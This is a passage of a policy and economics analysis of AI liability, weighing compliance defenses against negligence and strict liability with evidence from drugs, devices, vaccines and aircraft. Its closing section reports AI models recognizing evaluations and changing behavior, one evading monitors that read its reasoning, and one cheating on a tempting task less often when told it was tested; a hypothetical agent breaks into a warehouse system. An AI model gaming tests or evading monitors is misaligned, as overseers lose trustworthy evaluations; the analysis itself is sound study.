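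Liability makes use of what companies know about themselves, but it has weaknesses of its own, because some victims never sue and some companies cannot pay. A company facing liability alone chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make this sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the level of care *x* rises; *h* is the harm an accident would do; *y* is the value of what the company owns; and *q* is the chance that victims sue. Ideally for society, the company would count all of *h*, but it counts only the smaller of *h* and *y*, multiplied by *q*.

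When a regulator combines a safety rule with liability, every company must meet the rule and still pay for the harm it causes. The rule sets a minimum level of safety, and liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. The best minimum is then lower than it would be without liability, unless liability is so weak that no company would exceed the minimum.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for negligence when companies are unsure how much care a court will demand. They treat the safety rule as a floor, noting that no court at the time accepted compliance as a complete defense. If companies would otherwise take too little care, a floor helps. The best floor is generally below the socially best level of care, because the remaining threat of liability leads companies to raise their care from the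 floor to that level. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed one more mild assumption, which they supplied. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, find that combining liability and regulation can also be best when money cannot fully compensate the victim, as when someone dies.

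A regulator can sensibly write a modest rule if it expects courts to demand more than the rule does. If a legislature later makes compliance with that rule a complete defense, it removes the pressure from courts that made the modest rule adequate. A legislature that wants developers to be at fault only when they breach a rule therefore has to write a stricter rule than it would need if the rule were just a minimum. For example, adding a complete defense to SB 53 without also making its requirements much more demanding would be risky.

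### When the developer cannot pay

Strict liability seems to avoid the whole problem. The tests save Larkfield 6 in damages and the search saves it 8, so the company does both. No court has to decide what counts as a reasonable search.

This works only if Larkfield can pay for enough of the harm. If it can pay a share *s*, the search is worthwhile when 8*s* is at least 3, or *s* is at least 3/8. The tests are worthwhile when *s* is at least 1/3. If *s* is below 1/3, Larkfield takes neither precaution under strict liability.

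The share of the harm a developer would pay depends on how large a single accident would be. Suppose the harm of 12 represents a 1.2 percent chance of losing $1 billion, and the search reduces the chance to 0.4 percent. Larkfield will search if the company is worth at least $375 million. If the 12 instead represents a 0.012 percent chance of losing $100 billion, the expected harm is the same, but Larkfield would have to be worth at least $37.5 billion. The share falls further if some victims never sue. A company that could pay three-quarters of the harm but would face only half the possible claims would expect to pay just 3/8 of it.

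Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt the developer, because under negligence a careful company can hope to pay nothing. Under strict liability, a developer worth less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to prefer a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage to a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion, since either would bankrupt it.

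He also imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety programs to prevent a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns of this table show the calculated consequences, in millions of dollars.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Cost to developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
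| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society needs the comprehensive program, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give it a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive program, depending on how closely courts' standard of reasonable care tracks the reductions in risk. This is true of the advanced program, because if courts require it, the developer can spend 50 and owe nothing, which is better than the 60 it would expect to lose with the basic program. But if courts require the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend 200 to avoid losing 60, so it will stay with the basic program and accept that a disaster would bankrupt it. In this example, negligence does better than strict liability only if courts require less than the comprehensive program.

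A safety rule can succeed here where neither kind of liability does, because a regulator that can block the model's release until the developer adopts the comprehensive program doesn't have to rely on the developer's ability to pay for harm. In Shavell's model, when companies are sufficiently unlikely to face suit or too poor to pay, regulation alone does as well as regulation and liability together. In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four considerations in choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay, whether they can escape suit, and what each system costs to run. For advanced AI, developers know far more about the risk than regulators do, which favors liability, but the harm from the worst accidents could exceed any developer's assets, which favors regulation.

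A residual duty is therefore probably most useful for accidents like the warehouse break-in, where the victim knows whom to sue and the company can pay. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, the quality of the safety rule matters much more.

Insurance could restore some of the missing incentive, because an insurer that would have to pay has reason to monitor the developer's precautions. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes compulsory insurance for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. But he acknowledges evidence from other industries that insurers have sometimes encouraged "box-checking exercises" or hiding information to help customers avoid liability.

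A developer that cannot pay for an accident can also become more reckless afterward. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for but has not yet lost in court. It may "gamble for resurrection," taking even larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment. For an AI developer, that could mean racing to release a more powerful model.

### When liability causes too much caution

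The argument for a residual duty assumes that courts set the standard of reasonable care roughly correctly and that developers know what that standard is. Supporters of a compliance defense doubt both assumptions.

Suppose Larkfield could deepen its search by spending 4 million instead of 3 million, which would prevent 8.5 million in harm instead of 8 million. The extra million is not worth spending, because it prevents only half a million in harm. But Larkfield believes there is a 30 percent chance that a jury will find the ordinary search inadequate, and is sure that the deeper one would pass. If losing means paying for all 4 million in harm that remains after the ordinary search, Larkfield expects to pay 1.2 million. It therefore spends the extra million on the deeper search, and the total cost to society rises from 13 million to 13.5 million.

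In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a company minimizes the cost of care plus expected accident losses times the chance that a court will find its care inadequate. Companies that are only slightly unsure of the legal standard take too much care, because a little extra makes liability much less likely. Those that are very unsure take too little, because extra care hardly changes their chances in court. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology whose legal standard is very uncertain. AI is probably in the same position, so too little care is the more likely result. But companies that expect juries to demand far too much care will take too much, and a mandatory minimum will then add to the waste.

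Excess caution also depends on how courts treat causation. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a company found negligent pays for the whole accident. If Larkfield had to pay only for the 0.5 million in harm that the deeper search would have prevented, it would expect to lose 0.15 million and would not spend the extra million. The causation requirement should limit damages in this way. But as Ramakrishnan notes, courts often relax the proof of causation when victims would find it very hard to provide or when the evidence of carelessness is strong. This helps people with good claims against AI developers, but it also restores some of the pressure to take excessive precautions.

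Mistaken verdicts can do more damage by keeping useful products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) address this problem in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, arguing that when courts make errors and society gains more from innovation than the innovator does, compliance with safety standards should sometimes bar tort claims entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

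The example can show how this might happen. Suppose Larkfield expects to earn 6.5 from its model before paying for safety, and users will gain 20 beyond what they pay. If it runs the tests and the search, it keeps 1.5. But suppose that, whatever precautions it takes, there is a 25 percent chance that courts will wrongly make it pay for the 8 in harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. That costs 2 in expectation, so it cancels the model. Society loses

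20 + 1.5 − 8 = 13.5.

With a complete compliance defense, Larkfield releases the model after running only the tests. It keeps 4.5, users gain 20, and the remaining harm is 16, so the net benefit is 8.5. That is worse than a careful release but much better than no release.

Critics of compliance defenses should take this possibility seriously, though it arises only if courts make enough mistakes to stop a valuable product. So far, there is little sign that lawsuits are stopping the largest AI developers from releasing products. OpenAI kept releasing models after several families sued it in 2025. A smaller company with thin profits might be easier to deter. Finding out how compliance shields have affected the makers of drugs, medical devices and aircraft requires evidence rather than theory.

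### What a developer learns by looking

Searching for problems also leaves records that can weaken a company's legal position, an effect the example has left out so far. If Larkfield's researchers report that the agent sometimes breaks into locked systems, and the company fixes most but not all of the problem, the next victim's lawyer can use the report to show that Larkfield knew about it. The report may also help prove that the agent caused the damage, and may expose the company to punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct.

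Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main defects of tort liability for AI. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for bad news about their products, and lawsuits can strengthen those reasons. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products face regulators who can penalize them for failing to look for problems or report them, but AI developers face much less of this pressure. That is especially worrying because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. A developer that keeps a discovery to itself also deprives its competitors of a warning.

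Suppose the records from a search add 1.5 to the damages Larkfield expects to pay. The search now effectively costs 4.5. The chance of liability needed to make it worthwhile rises from 3/8 to 4.5/8, or about 56 percent, so a 50 percent chance is no longer enough.

A weak residual duty can be worse than none. If the chance of liability is only 10 percent, searching saves Larkfield 0.8 in damages for preventable harm, but the records of the search add 1.5 to its costs. Suppose searching would also bring the company 3.5 in customer goodwill. Under breach-only fault it would search, because the gain of 3.5 exceeds the cost of 3. Under the weak residual duty it would not, because the gain would be 4.3 and the cost 4.5. With these numbers, the duty discourages searching whenever the chance of liability is below 1.5/8, or about 19 percent. This is a better argument for breach-only fault than the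 claim that companies will be careful without any threat of suit, but it applies only to developers that have some other reason to search.

Strict liability would not solve the problem. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad behavior could still raise punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Proof that a model caused the harm would become even more costly, because the developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it took care. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep logs that help victims trace an attack. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, tracing is much harder. Both strict liability and negligence therefore give the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, however, a jury might find that choice careless, which gives the developer a reason to avoid it.

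Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that injure people and fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. If the chance of ordinary liability were 30 percent, Larkfield would save 2.4 by searching, at an effective cost of 4.5, so an expected penalty of more than 2.1 for failing to search would make the search worthwhile again. But he doubts that changing liability alone would be enough, especially for harms larger than a developer could pay for. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before an accident and let independent experts or officials check the work. This duty to investigate would itself be a safety rule, so the checks would need to be strong enough to distinguish a serious search from a token one.

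## Evidence from drugs, medical devices and aircraft

No one has run a randomized experiment to test whether a compliance defense makes companies less careful. But changes in American law, some of them abrupt, have altered who can sue the makers of drugs, medical devices and small aircraft, and economists have used those changes to estimate the effects on safety. Some of the laws protected companies because they had obeyed a safety rule. Others protected a whole industry, so they are weaker evidence about compliance defenses.

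### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

From 1995 until early 2024, Michigan gave drug companies the strongest compliance defense of any state. If the FDA had approved a drug, its maker and seller were immune from product liability suits, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024). Gander Newsroom's *Whitmer Signs Law Making It Easier to Sue Drug Companies* (2023) reports that the immunity applied only if the company had labeled the drug properly and had not won approval by bribing officials or lying to them.

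Patients found the exception for dishonesty very hard to use. They had to prove that the company had intentionally withheld information from the FDA or misled it, and that the agency would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman* that policing fraud on the FDA is the agency's own job. Lower courts disagreed about whether that ruling also prevented patients from using Michigan's exception.

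In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that federal law blocked the fraud exception to the state's immunity for drugmakers, unless the FDA itself had found fraud. Two years later, in *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert*, the federal appeals court in New York disagreed in a case brought by Michigan residents who said that Rezulin, a diabetes drug, had injured them. It reasoned that these patients were bringing ordinary injury claims and needed to show fraud only to defeat a defense.

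When the New York case reached the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice emphasized in its brief, *Warner-Lambert Co. LLC v. Kent*, that private parties cannot enforce the federal drug statute. Anyone who suspects that a company defrauded the FDA can petition the agency to act. The justices split four to four in 2008, so the case set no precedent for other courts. Most have sided with *Garcia*, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Breaks Buckman Tie*. Yeary (2022), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, describes the exception still blocking patients' claims almost two decades after *Garcia*.

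Courts therefore interpreted the same Michigan statute differently. The *Garcia* reading, which another court later adopted for the similar exception in Texas, does not help patients when the deception succeeds. A legislature that copies this exception into an AI safe harbor could face the same problem if a federal agency ever takes charge of AI testing.

Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a repeal of Michigan's immunity for drug companies in December 2023, and it took effect in February 2024. *Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (Michigan Governor's Office, 2023) describes Michigan as the last state to let patients sue. That description leaves out weaker protections, such as the presumption in Texas, but no other state still had full immunity.

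No published study seems to have measured whether the immunity made drugs less safe, and any effect would be hard to measure because drug companies develop one product for the whole country. Michigan has about 3 percent of the US population, so a company that would otherwise expect to pay $100 million in damages over a drug would still expect to pay about $97 million. The difference gives the company little reason to run a smaller trial or hold back a warning. Although Michigan residents lost their claims, nearly all the pressure on the companies remained because residents of other states could still sue.

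An AI developer also sells much the same model everywhere. If one state adopted a compliance defense for AI, it would probably change developers' behavior very little and leave injured residents without compensation. A federal defense would remove the pressure of lawsuits in every state at once, and we cannot predict the effects of that from Michigan's experience.

Doctors practice locally, so they have more reason than national drug companies to react to one state's law. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, found that a greater risk of punitive damages seems to increase prescription drug use in states that don't cap damages for losses such as pain and suffering, and to decrease it in states that do. Their explanation starts from this difference between companies and doctors, because a single state can shift liability from one to the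 other. The finding is about how many people take a drug, so it doesn't show whether companies make the drug any safer.

### What Vioxx shows about approval

Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a good test of how much regulatory approval should count, because the drug's main danger became clear only after it was on sale. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, and the label did not warn of heart attacks. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis found that heart attacks were several times as common among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck sent the results to the FDA and suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The label did not describe the results until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo also found a higher risk.

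Three years later, the company agreed to set up a $4.85 billion fund for users who had suffered heart attacks or strokes (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010, *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*).

Suppose two people had heart attacks in 2001 after taking Vioxx, one in Ohio and one in Michigan. The Ohio patient could argue that Merck should have warned doctors as soon as it saw the trial results, and Merck could cite the FDA's approval in reply. The Michigan patient first had to overcome the immunity by showing that Merck had deceived the FDA, and slowness to warn was not enough. *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*, an earlier legislative analysis by VanHuyse, records that even a $20 million suit against Merck by Michigan's attorney general was dismissed in 2011 because of the immunity.

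This is a strong argument against treating a one-time approval as conclusive. The FDA approved the drug in 1999, before the later evidence existed, but Michigan law gave that approval the same force in 2001. An AI developer that passes every test before release and learns of a new danger a month later would be in Merck's position.

Vioxx is much weaker evidence that immunity makes companies careless. Nearly all its users lived in states where they could sue, yet the drug stayed on the market for more than four years after the first trial. Any failures at Merck therefore happened under the ordinary rule, which treats compliance as evidence of care but still holds companies to a duty of care beyond compliance.

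*Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* (Garber 2013), a review for the RAND Corporation, includes case histories of Vioxx, Rezulin and several other drugs that led to mass lawsuits. Garber concludes that nobody can determine whether the social benefits of drug liability exceed its costs. He is more definite about incentives. Holding companies liable for failing to give safety information to the FDA and prescribers tends to discourage such failures, but liability also encourages companies to write warnings that don't work. A label that lists every conceivable side effect may help a company in court but be of little use to a doctor. Lawsuits can therefore encourage box-ticking too, which counts against the assumption that a residual duty always produces real safety.

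### Vaccines and the case for a shield

The most favorable evidence for protecting companies comes from vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits over vaccine injuries multiplied and vaccine prices rose quickly. Philipson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that liability accounted for up to 90 percent of the price of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The estimate came from comparing that price with the price of a similar vaccine without the pertussis component, which cost almost nothing to add but led to most of the lawsuits. Congress then created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays injured people from a tax on vaccines and shields manufacturers from most suits.

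Philipson and colleagues found that prices fell after the program began and found no evidence that vaccines became less safe. They explain that where the FDA already demands enough safety, liability only adds cost, which is the economic argument for a compliance defense. They limit the argument to conduct that a public agency actually oversees, and they would keep liability for fraud.

The main weakness is that finding no evidence of harm does not show there was none, because serious vaccine injuries are rare enough that a modest increase could be hard to detect. Doctors had also studied the risks of the manufacturers' products for years, so there was less left to discover than with a new kind of product.

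The program also lets a child injured by a vaccine claim from the fund without proving that anyone was careless, whereas under breach-only fault Larkfield's warehouse owner gets nothing from anyone. Legislators who cite vaccines as a precedent for an AI shield should say whether they also propose the tax and the fund.

### Medical devices after *Riegel*

*Riegel*, the 2008 decision that shielded devices with full premarket approval but not those cleared through the 510(k) route, offers a more direct test.

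Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched 45 leading device companies' applications to the FDA with mass lawsuits in the federal courts from 1995 to 2020. To measure the effect of *Riegel*, they compared fully approved devices with the 510(k) devices that had generated the most reports of malfunctions and injuries. Lawsuits over the fully approved devices fell significantly after 2008 relative to the others, although plaintiffs' lawyers tried to get around the protection *Riegel* gave companies by alleging manufacturing defects.

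They did not measure whether the newly protected devices became more dangerous. Gentry and McMichael (2020) come closer to doing so in *Responses to Liability Immunization*. They found that after *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk categories, which suggests that companies were more willing to sell products whose risks they no longer had to pay for. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors.

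More approvals of risky devices could be good or bad for patients, since some of these devices, like the heart pump for children, help patients who have no better choice. The study shows that companies respond to immunity, but it doesn't show whether patients are worse off, because it doesn't count injuries or lives saved.

Galasso and Luo found that companies were about 40 percent less likely to submit a new device for FDA review in the product category at issue while they were defending a mass lawsuit. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. The decline was about half as large for other companies in the category. Innovation recovered around the second year after the litigation ended, and the slowdown did not spread to other kinds of devices.

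The devices that companies did introduce during litigation had fewer reports of injury and death, and a smaller share of their reports were serious. Devices introduced afterward did better still. The companies also applied for more safety-related patents during the lawsuits, identified by words such as "reliable" and "failure" in their titles and abstracts. All these devices had to satisfy the FDA, so the results suggest fear of liability led companies to do more than the agency required.

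But the researchers had no data on how often doctors used each device. If a lawsuit frightened doctors away from a product, reports of injury would fall even if the product was no safer. Reports might also fall because doctors stopped using it on their sickest patients. The patent results avoid that problem, but a patent shows what a company was working on, not whether the work prevented injuries.

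Companies also seemed to wait until litigation had ended before introducing redesigned products, perhaps because a better design can help prove that the old one was defective. Larkfield's internal research raises a similar problem, since looking for a danger creates evidence about it. A residual duty may therefore delay a fix after an accident, even if it encourages care beforehand.

Between 1999 and 2019, an FDA program let some manufacturers file summary reports that the agency did not publish, and it collected 5.8 million of them. Galasso and Luo found that published reports, which victims' lawyers could see, made lawsuits more likely, while the unpublished ones had no such effect. If states keep AI incident reports confidential, liability may discipline developers less than the written law suggests.

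### Losing a compliance defense

The closest test of the worry about checkbox compliance comes from companies that lost a compliance defense rather than gained one. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need full approval, Class II devices usually go through the 510(k) route, and Class I devices mostly need no review before sale. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a lower class.

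In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the makers of many Class II devices substantial protection from lawsuits. When a device type moved to Class I, its makers could sell new versions without FDA review, but they could no longer cite that review as a defense in court. Injuries should have risen if review was the main thing preventing them, but might have fallen if the legal protection had been making companies complacent.

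Rogers used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in injuries for the affected device types and subtracts the change over the same period for similar types whose rules stayed the same. This removes trends common to both groups. Many of the rule changes followed a 1990 statute that led the FDA to reclassify devices in batches, using a cutoff it had not disclosed, so companies had little chance to prepare.

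Hospitalizations fell 61 to 71 percent below what Rogers would otherwise have expected. Deaths fell by 40 to 70 percent, though he calls that result only suggestive. The average device type had caused 0.2 deaths a year before the change, so the estimate means roughly one death avoided per device type every 7 to 13 years. Companies also became about twice as likely to file a patent emphasizing safety.

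Ending review also brought in new competitors, who may have made better products, but two of Rogers's findings suggest that liability, rather than competition, made devices safer. Safety improved most among large companies, which have the most to lose in court, and least among small ones that could escape liability through bankruptcy. In 2015, the FDA also lifted review for another group of devices, which had no compliance defense left to lose, and their safety did not detectably change.

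The analysis is good, but it rests on indirect comparisons. Most of the injury figures are raw counts. Rogers could adjust for use in only 15 of the device types that moved from Class II to Class I, though the adjusted results looked similar. The Supreme Court cut back the protection for Class II devices in *Lohr* in 1996, so some companies would have lost part of their defense even if the FDA had not reclassified their devices.

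The devices were also very different from a frontier AI model. They were low-risk products such as ventilator tubing, and the results depended on how long the device type had existed. Rogers estimates that the share of reports involving serious harm stopped rising after deregulation only for device types that had existed for about 63 years. For devices moving from Class III to Class II, where the compliance defense stayed in place, the corresponding age was about 30 years, and overall injuries did not change significantly. Engineers who know how a product fails know what to spend money on when lawsuits threaten, but AI agents have been sold for only a few years.

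The study therefore supports keeping companies at risk of liability even when they have obeyed the rules. It does not support scrapping the rules for AI and relying on lawsuits, although readers might assume so from its title. Rogers also suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance.

### Suppliers that stopped selling

Liability can also do a lot of damage when it falls on the wrong company. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made with a DuPont polymer began harming patients. The implants' manufacturer went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont, which had earned very little from supplying the material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

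*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used this episode to compare patenting in implants that relied on such materials with patenting in other medical technologies. Patenting in the affected implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not. A supplier can leave a small, risky market without losing much, while the company that needs its material has no alternative.

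In 1998 Congress protected these suppliers with a narrow compliance defense. An injured patient generally cannot sue a company that only supplied raw materials or components, unless what it supplied failed to meet the contract or specifications. This makes more sense than a general shield because patients can still sue the implant maker, which chooses the material and designs the finished product.

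A developer that licenses a general-purpose model to a hospital software company for a small fee could be in a similar position to DuPont. Larkfield is not, because it built the agent that broke into the warehouse and could have tested it. The study measures innovation rather than injuries, so it shows that liability reduced innovation but not how much it improved safety.

### Why old aircraft had fewer accidents

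Supporters of limiting liability can point to small aircraft. By the early 1980s, the typical manufacturer faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year, some over planes that had been flying for decades. Cessna, one of the largest, stopped making small piston aircraft. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most claims against manufacturers over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. By 2001 the typical manufacturer faced about 80 suits.

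Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found fewer crashes when aircraft manufacturers could no longer be sued, although critics might have expected more. As described in a working-paper version (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008), they followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the national registry from 1982 to 2003 and estimated how each plane's chance of an accident changed after its manufacturer was no longer liable, allowing for the plane's age, model and year of manufacture.

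Helland and Tabarrok could make two comparisons because about 70 percent of aircraft lost their coverage at once in 1994, while others lost it later, as each turned 18. The chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent in the first comparison and almost 12 percent in the second. When they pretended that Congress had passed the act in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should have. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, puts the published estimate slightly higher, at 13.6 percent.

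They attribute the improvement to owners and pilots. If a manufacturer pays a share *s* of the losses from a crash, the owner bears the rest. In the notation of reasonable care, an owner who thinks only about money takes a precaution when

*B* < (1 − *s*) × *PL*,

and the manufacturer takes one when

*B* < *s* × *PL*.

Suppose an extra inspection costs the owner $300 and prevents $400 in expected losses. The owner will pay for it if they bear all the losses, but not if the manufacturer would pay half, because the inspection would then save the owner only $200. This is an example of what economists call moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when someone else pays.

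The evidence on behavior mostly fits. After the act, people retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed solely on weather, since the planes in them should be closer to a random sample of all planes. In those accidents, crews without coverage were more likely to be wearing seat belts and to have filed a flight plan, and their planes were more likely to have been inspected in the past year.

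The result is less certain for serious crashes. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that the act prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year, assuming that fatal accidents declined in proportion to the rest. But when they separated accidents by severity, they found a decline only in minor ones. Minor accidents were 12 percent of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce an 11 percent decline overall. They say themselves that a decline this large is not believable. Some owners may have stopped reporting minor damage once they had nobody to sue.

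Even if the full 11 percent is right, the study provides almost no evidence about how manufacturers respond to a liability shield. They had designed and built these planes at least 18 years earlier, when they still expected to be sued. Helland and Tabarrok regard this as a strength because it isolates the behavior of owners. For a new product, their model predicts that manufacturers would take less care and owners would take more, but it does not predict which effect would be larger. An AI developer that gains a compliance defense still has its next model to build, so the defense could affect how much care it takes.

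Manufacturers gained this protection because a plane was old, not because they had obeyed a safety rule, so it gave them no reason to put passing tests ahead of other safety work.

The pilots' response also depended on their ability to control the danger. They can inspect a plane, avoid flying at night or wear a seat belt. The warehouse owner could have secured the control system better, but had never heard of Larkfield's agent and could not supervise it.

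Congress seems to have recognized the difference. In a law review article on the act, Rodriguez describes exceptions that Congress included to keep it fair, including one that preserves claims for people who were not aboard the aircraft. If an old plane crashes into a house, the family inside can still sue the manufacturer. An AI law modeled on the aircraft act would therefore preserve the warehouse owner's claim and restrict only the grocery chain's. The chain resembles a pilot because it chose to use the agent and could have watched it more closely.

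Broader studies of tort reform do not resolve the matter. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Rubin and Shepherd found that several kinds of state limits on liability were associated with fewer accidental deaths, and one kind with more. Helland and Tabarrok call the study an indirect test because it covers all kinds of accidents. Most of the reforms also limited damages whether or not the defendant had obeyed a safety rule. They may have saved lives by making medical care cheaper, for instance, which would be weak evidence about AI developers.

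### How much of the evidence concerns compliance

The table separates protection that a company earned by satisfying a regulator from protection that it received for some other reason.

| Study | Change in the law | Did protection depend on a regulator's approval? | What happened to injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Class II devices lost review and the compliance defense | Yes | Serious injuries fell |
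| Gentry and McMichael | *Riegel* shielded fully approved devices | Yes | Not measured; more high-risk approvals |
| Philipson and colleagues | A fund replaced most vaccine lawsuits | Only partly | No evidence of an increase |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Manufacturers' liability ended for old aircraft | No | Minor accidents fell |

Only Rogers measures injuries after a change in a true compliance defense. Companies appear to have made safer products once they could no longer cite FDA clearance in their defense, which supports the worry about checkbox compliance. Galasso and Luo's finding that devices became safer during and after lawsuits and the increase in high-risk approvals after *Riegel* also support it, though less clearly. Michigan's law and Vioxx show how a compliance defense can leave victims without a claim when a danger emerges after approval, but they do not show that the defense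 changed what companies did.

The vaccine program is evidence against the worry, because it suggests that a liability shield need not reduce safety when a capable regulator has already set a demanding standard. The implant suppliers' experience and the slowdown in new devices during litigation show that liability has harmful effects, which a compliance defense might reduce. The aircraft study is evidence against the broader claim that less liability always means more accidents, but it provides little evidence about developers or bystanders.

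None of these studies examined whether staff inside companies were doing only the minimum needed to pass a test. They also involve products that the FDA or the Federal Aviation Administration had regulated for years, under rules based on long experience of how those products fail. If a compliance defense weakened safety even for simple devices under FDA review, giving one to AI developers is more worrying, because their rules require much less.

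## How firms and AI models pass a test without being safe

A product can satisfy a regulator and still hurt someone in three main ways, which injury counts like those in Rogers's study can't show. Someone may have gamed the test, so that the product behaves better under test than in use. The test may measure the wrong thing. Or the harm may come from a hazard that nobody listed.

Courts condemn gaming most easily, because a company that games a test usually knows it is doing so. AI complicates this because a model can behave differently when tested, even if no one at the company arranged it.

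### Diesel cars that recognized the laboratory

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of a 2013 study in which West Virginia University engineers drove three diesel cars on American roads with exhaust-measuring equipment on board. The federal limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, yet both cars met it when tested on rollers in a government laboratory in California. A BMW X5, a heavier vehicle, mostly met the limit on the road, so it was achievable.

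In September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen's software recognized the official test and ran the emissions controls fully only while the test lasted. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Running the controls all the time would have used more fuel or required more refills of the fluid that cleans the exhaust. Volkswagen had blamed technical faults for more than a year, and it admitted the truth only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a better explanation.

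Breach-only fault works reasonably well against this kind of gaming once somebody discovers it. American law bans such software separately from the emissions limit, so Volkswagen had broken a rule even though its cars passed the test. The weakness was detection, since these cars had been on sale since the 2009 model year. Whoever approved the software presumably thought the chance of being caught was far below the 30 percent at which honest testing became cheaper for Larkfield.

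Carmakers also widened the gap between laboratory and road emissions without using secret software. *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), by the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the road tests, compared official carbon dioxide figures for new European cars with figures from ordinary driving. Real emissions were about 9 percent above the official figures in 2001 and 42 percent above them in 2015. Much of the increase came from carmakers making fuller use of tolerances in the test rules. This broke no rule, so they would not have been at fault under a regime that defines fault only as a breach.

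### Models that recognize an evaluation

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It became widely known in October 2025, when *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests. The information came from the model's system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a new model. Later cards also describe this behavior, and in the one for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did.

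A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so in Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models.

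Mythos 5.2's 43 percent score records that awareness affected a choice, but not whether the choice became safer or more dangerous, so it doesn't mean that 43 percent of the model's good behavior is for show. As cheema complains, the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, which a regulator would need to know.

OpenAI's models show a similar trend. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That makes the trend harder to track, because a model's written reasoning is one of the main places testers look for signs that it knows it is being tested.

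A small experiment suggests that a model's test result can depend heavily on whether the model is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

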